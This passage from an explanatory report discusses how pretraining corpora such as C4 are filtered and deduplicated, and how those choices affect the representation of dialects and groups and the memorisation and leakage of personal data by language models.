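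Keeping more text does not guarantee a fair picture of a group. Annotators thought 51% of the C4 texts in which they recognised African American English were probably not by native speakers. Some were posts by companies imitating the dialect. The annotators also judged that about a quarter reinforced stereotypes, though they hardly agreed on which ones. The word list removed many texts of this kind.

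Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, compared C4's word list with three other filters on sentences from a 2024 web crawl. Among sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged, the word list flagged 77% of those that mentioned transgender people and 49% of those that mentioned cisgender people. For women and men, the figures were 61% and 47%. The word list therefore accounts for more of the removals for some groups, but these rates don't measure how often it removes an ordinary sentence about them.

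Two students reviewed 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of the text that the filters flagged. The sample deliberately included many sentences that the automated systems disagreed on, so the figure probably overstates how often filters are wrong.

These filters do little to protect privacy in the text they keep. Stranisci and colleagues ran Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, on the sentences that had passed all four filters. A third of the sentences it flagged as unsafe had a privacy problem, which none of the four filters is designed to detect. Filtering protects the people on the pages it removes, but it also removes information about their communities. When a filter drops a blog about a same-sex wedding, the model is trained without the couple's details, but also without an ordinary account of such a marriage. Deas and colleagues warn that collecting more text from a community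 without its consent may increase the privacy risks for its members.

### What recent corpora do instead

Some curators leave the filtering to the user. RedPajama-v2, for example, comes with precomputed quality measures for each page. Of the corpora that Deas and colleagues studied, it had the largest share of African American English, at 0.18%, compared with 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only highly educational pages. This comparison slightly overstates the difference, because anyone who trains on RedPajama-v2 will probably filter it first.

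Others choose their sources more carefully. The documentation of the *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026), a Dutch-first collection, states that any large corpus under-represents many demographic groups. Its developers left out Reddit and Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, and chose mostly curated and moderated text to reduce bias and offensive content. Bias can vary by source. In C4, 73% of emotionally charged words near "Jewish" were positive, compared with 66% near "Arab". Dodge and colleagues found a smaller gap in the corpus's New York Times articles and none in its Al Jazeera articles. However, curated sources probably contain less informal writing, where many dialects appear.

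For languages with little text online, curators can generate more. *BhashaKritika* (2025) describes synthetic text in Indian languages that its developers generated from web pages. They measured social bias in both and found less in the synthetic text. They also tried, on a small scale, to reduce religious bias in Hindi texts.

Documentation of personal data mostly covers contact details. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026) reports a search of C4 and the Pile, another widely used corpus, for email addresses and phone numbers. The creators of ROOTS, the corpus behind the BLOOM language model, used an early version of the same search rules. Such rules do not find names or stories about a person's health.

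For many models, outsiders cannot check even this much. Deas and colleagues could not examine the data behind GPT-4o or Llama 3. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), an audit of 41 model entries from 17 families, notes that access to a model's weights does not ensure access to its training data. The audit examines whether later releases still disclose what earlier ones did, because a company's documentation can get worse between versions.

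### Deduplication

Web text contains repeated passages, such as advertisements, quotations and legal notices. *Merlin* (2026) cites duplication rates of 6.7% for C4, 18.6% for a corpus of news articles and 21.7% for ROOTS. Removing identical pages leaves some of this repetition in place, because different pages can share paragraphs.

Repeating a passage in the training data makes a language model much more likely to reproduce it. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022) compared large amounts of text generated by several models with the models' training data. The models produced a passage that occurred ten times in the data about 1,000 times as often as one that occurred once.

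They also compared two models of the same size, one trained on C4 and the other on a version without exact repeats of 50 or more tokens (words or parts of words). In a million samples, the first model reproduced 1,427,212 different 400-character passages from its training data and the second only 68,090, about a twentieth as many. Two of three membership inference methods were also much less accurate on the second model. The third, which compares the model with another language model, was almost unaffected.

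This protection does little harm to model performance. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* that deduplication did not make models worse at predicting text and sometimes improved them, even though they trained on less data.

However, deduplication conflicts with correcting bias by repeating underrepresented text. For example, a curator could raise a dialect's share from 0.1% to about 1% of pages by including each of its pages ten times. If the relationship that Kandpal and colleagues measured holds, the model would then reproduce those pages about 1,000 times as often.

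### People mentioned only once

Deduplication mainly helps people whose details occur in repeated text, because it does not change a passage that occurs only once. People mentioned once already face a lower risk. In *On the Privacy of LLMs*, Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) tried to extract email addresses that came from the published emails of the energy company Enron. They recovered 0.2% of the addresses that occurred once in the training data (3 of 1,806) and 27% of those that occurred at least 50 times (1,191 of 4,422).

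But models can also leak text that occurs only once in their training data, and most text occurs only once. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) examined Comma, a model trained on the Common Pile corpus. Without any prompt, the model produced 1,767 texts that copied at least 50 tokens in a row from the training data. In 18% of them, the first 50 tokens of the copied passage occurred only once in that data.

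Failing to extract text from a model also does not prove that the model hasn't memorized it. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) notes that repeated sampling may recover text that a model does not give as its most likely answer. Kandpal and colleagues found that membership inference, which tests whether a passage was in the training data, was close to chance on average for passages that occur there once. Yet with a threshold that wrongly flagged only 0.1% of text outside the training data, their best method still detected 10% of these passages, 100 times as many as random guessing.

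Their models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, which is small today. Research summarised in *FictionalQA* (2025) found that larger models memorise more and need fewer repetitions to do so. The results for single mentions may therefore understate the risk in current models.

Deduplication also misses personal details that recur in different passages, such as an address that appears in hundreds of different emails. In a sample of 10,000 records from the Enron data, *Randomized Masked Finetuning* (2025) counted one address 879 times, while most occurred once or twice. It proposes masking the repeated occurrences of an address. Exact matching misses near-copies too, such as a news story that two websites edit differently. *Merlin* cites research in which near-copies added to memorisation at about 0.8 times the rate of exact copies.

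A person mentioned once in the training data may be exposed because someone with a similar name appears elsewhere in it. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) studied 177 email addresses that had no exact duplicates but that models memorised during further training. When the researchers removed texts containing similar names from that training data and trained again, the models no longer memorised 167 of the addresses.

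The order in which a curator masks and deduplicates also matters. Suppose the bank's 1,000 letters are identical except for the customer's name. If the bank deduplicates first, it finds no exact copies. If it masks first, the 910 masked letters become identical and it can delete all but one, while the 90 letters with missed names remain. Deduplication then raises the share of letters containing a minority name from 6% to 66% (60 of 91). The bank can avoid this by also looking for near-copies and keeping a masked letter from each set.
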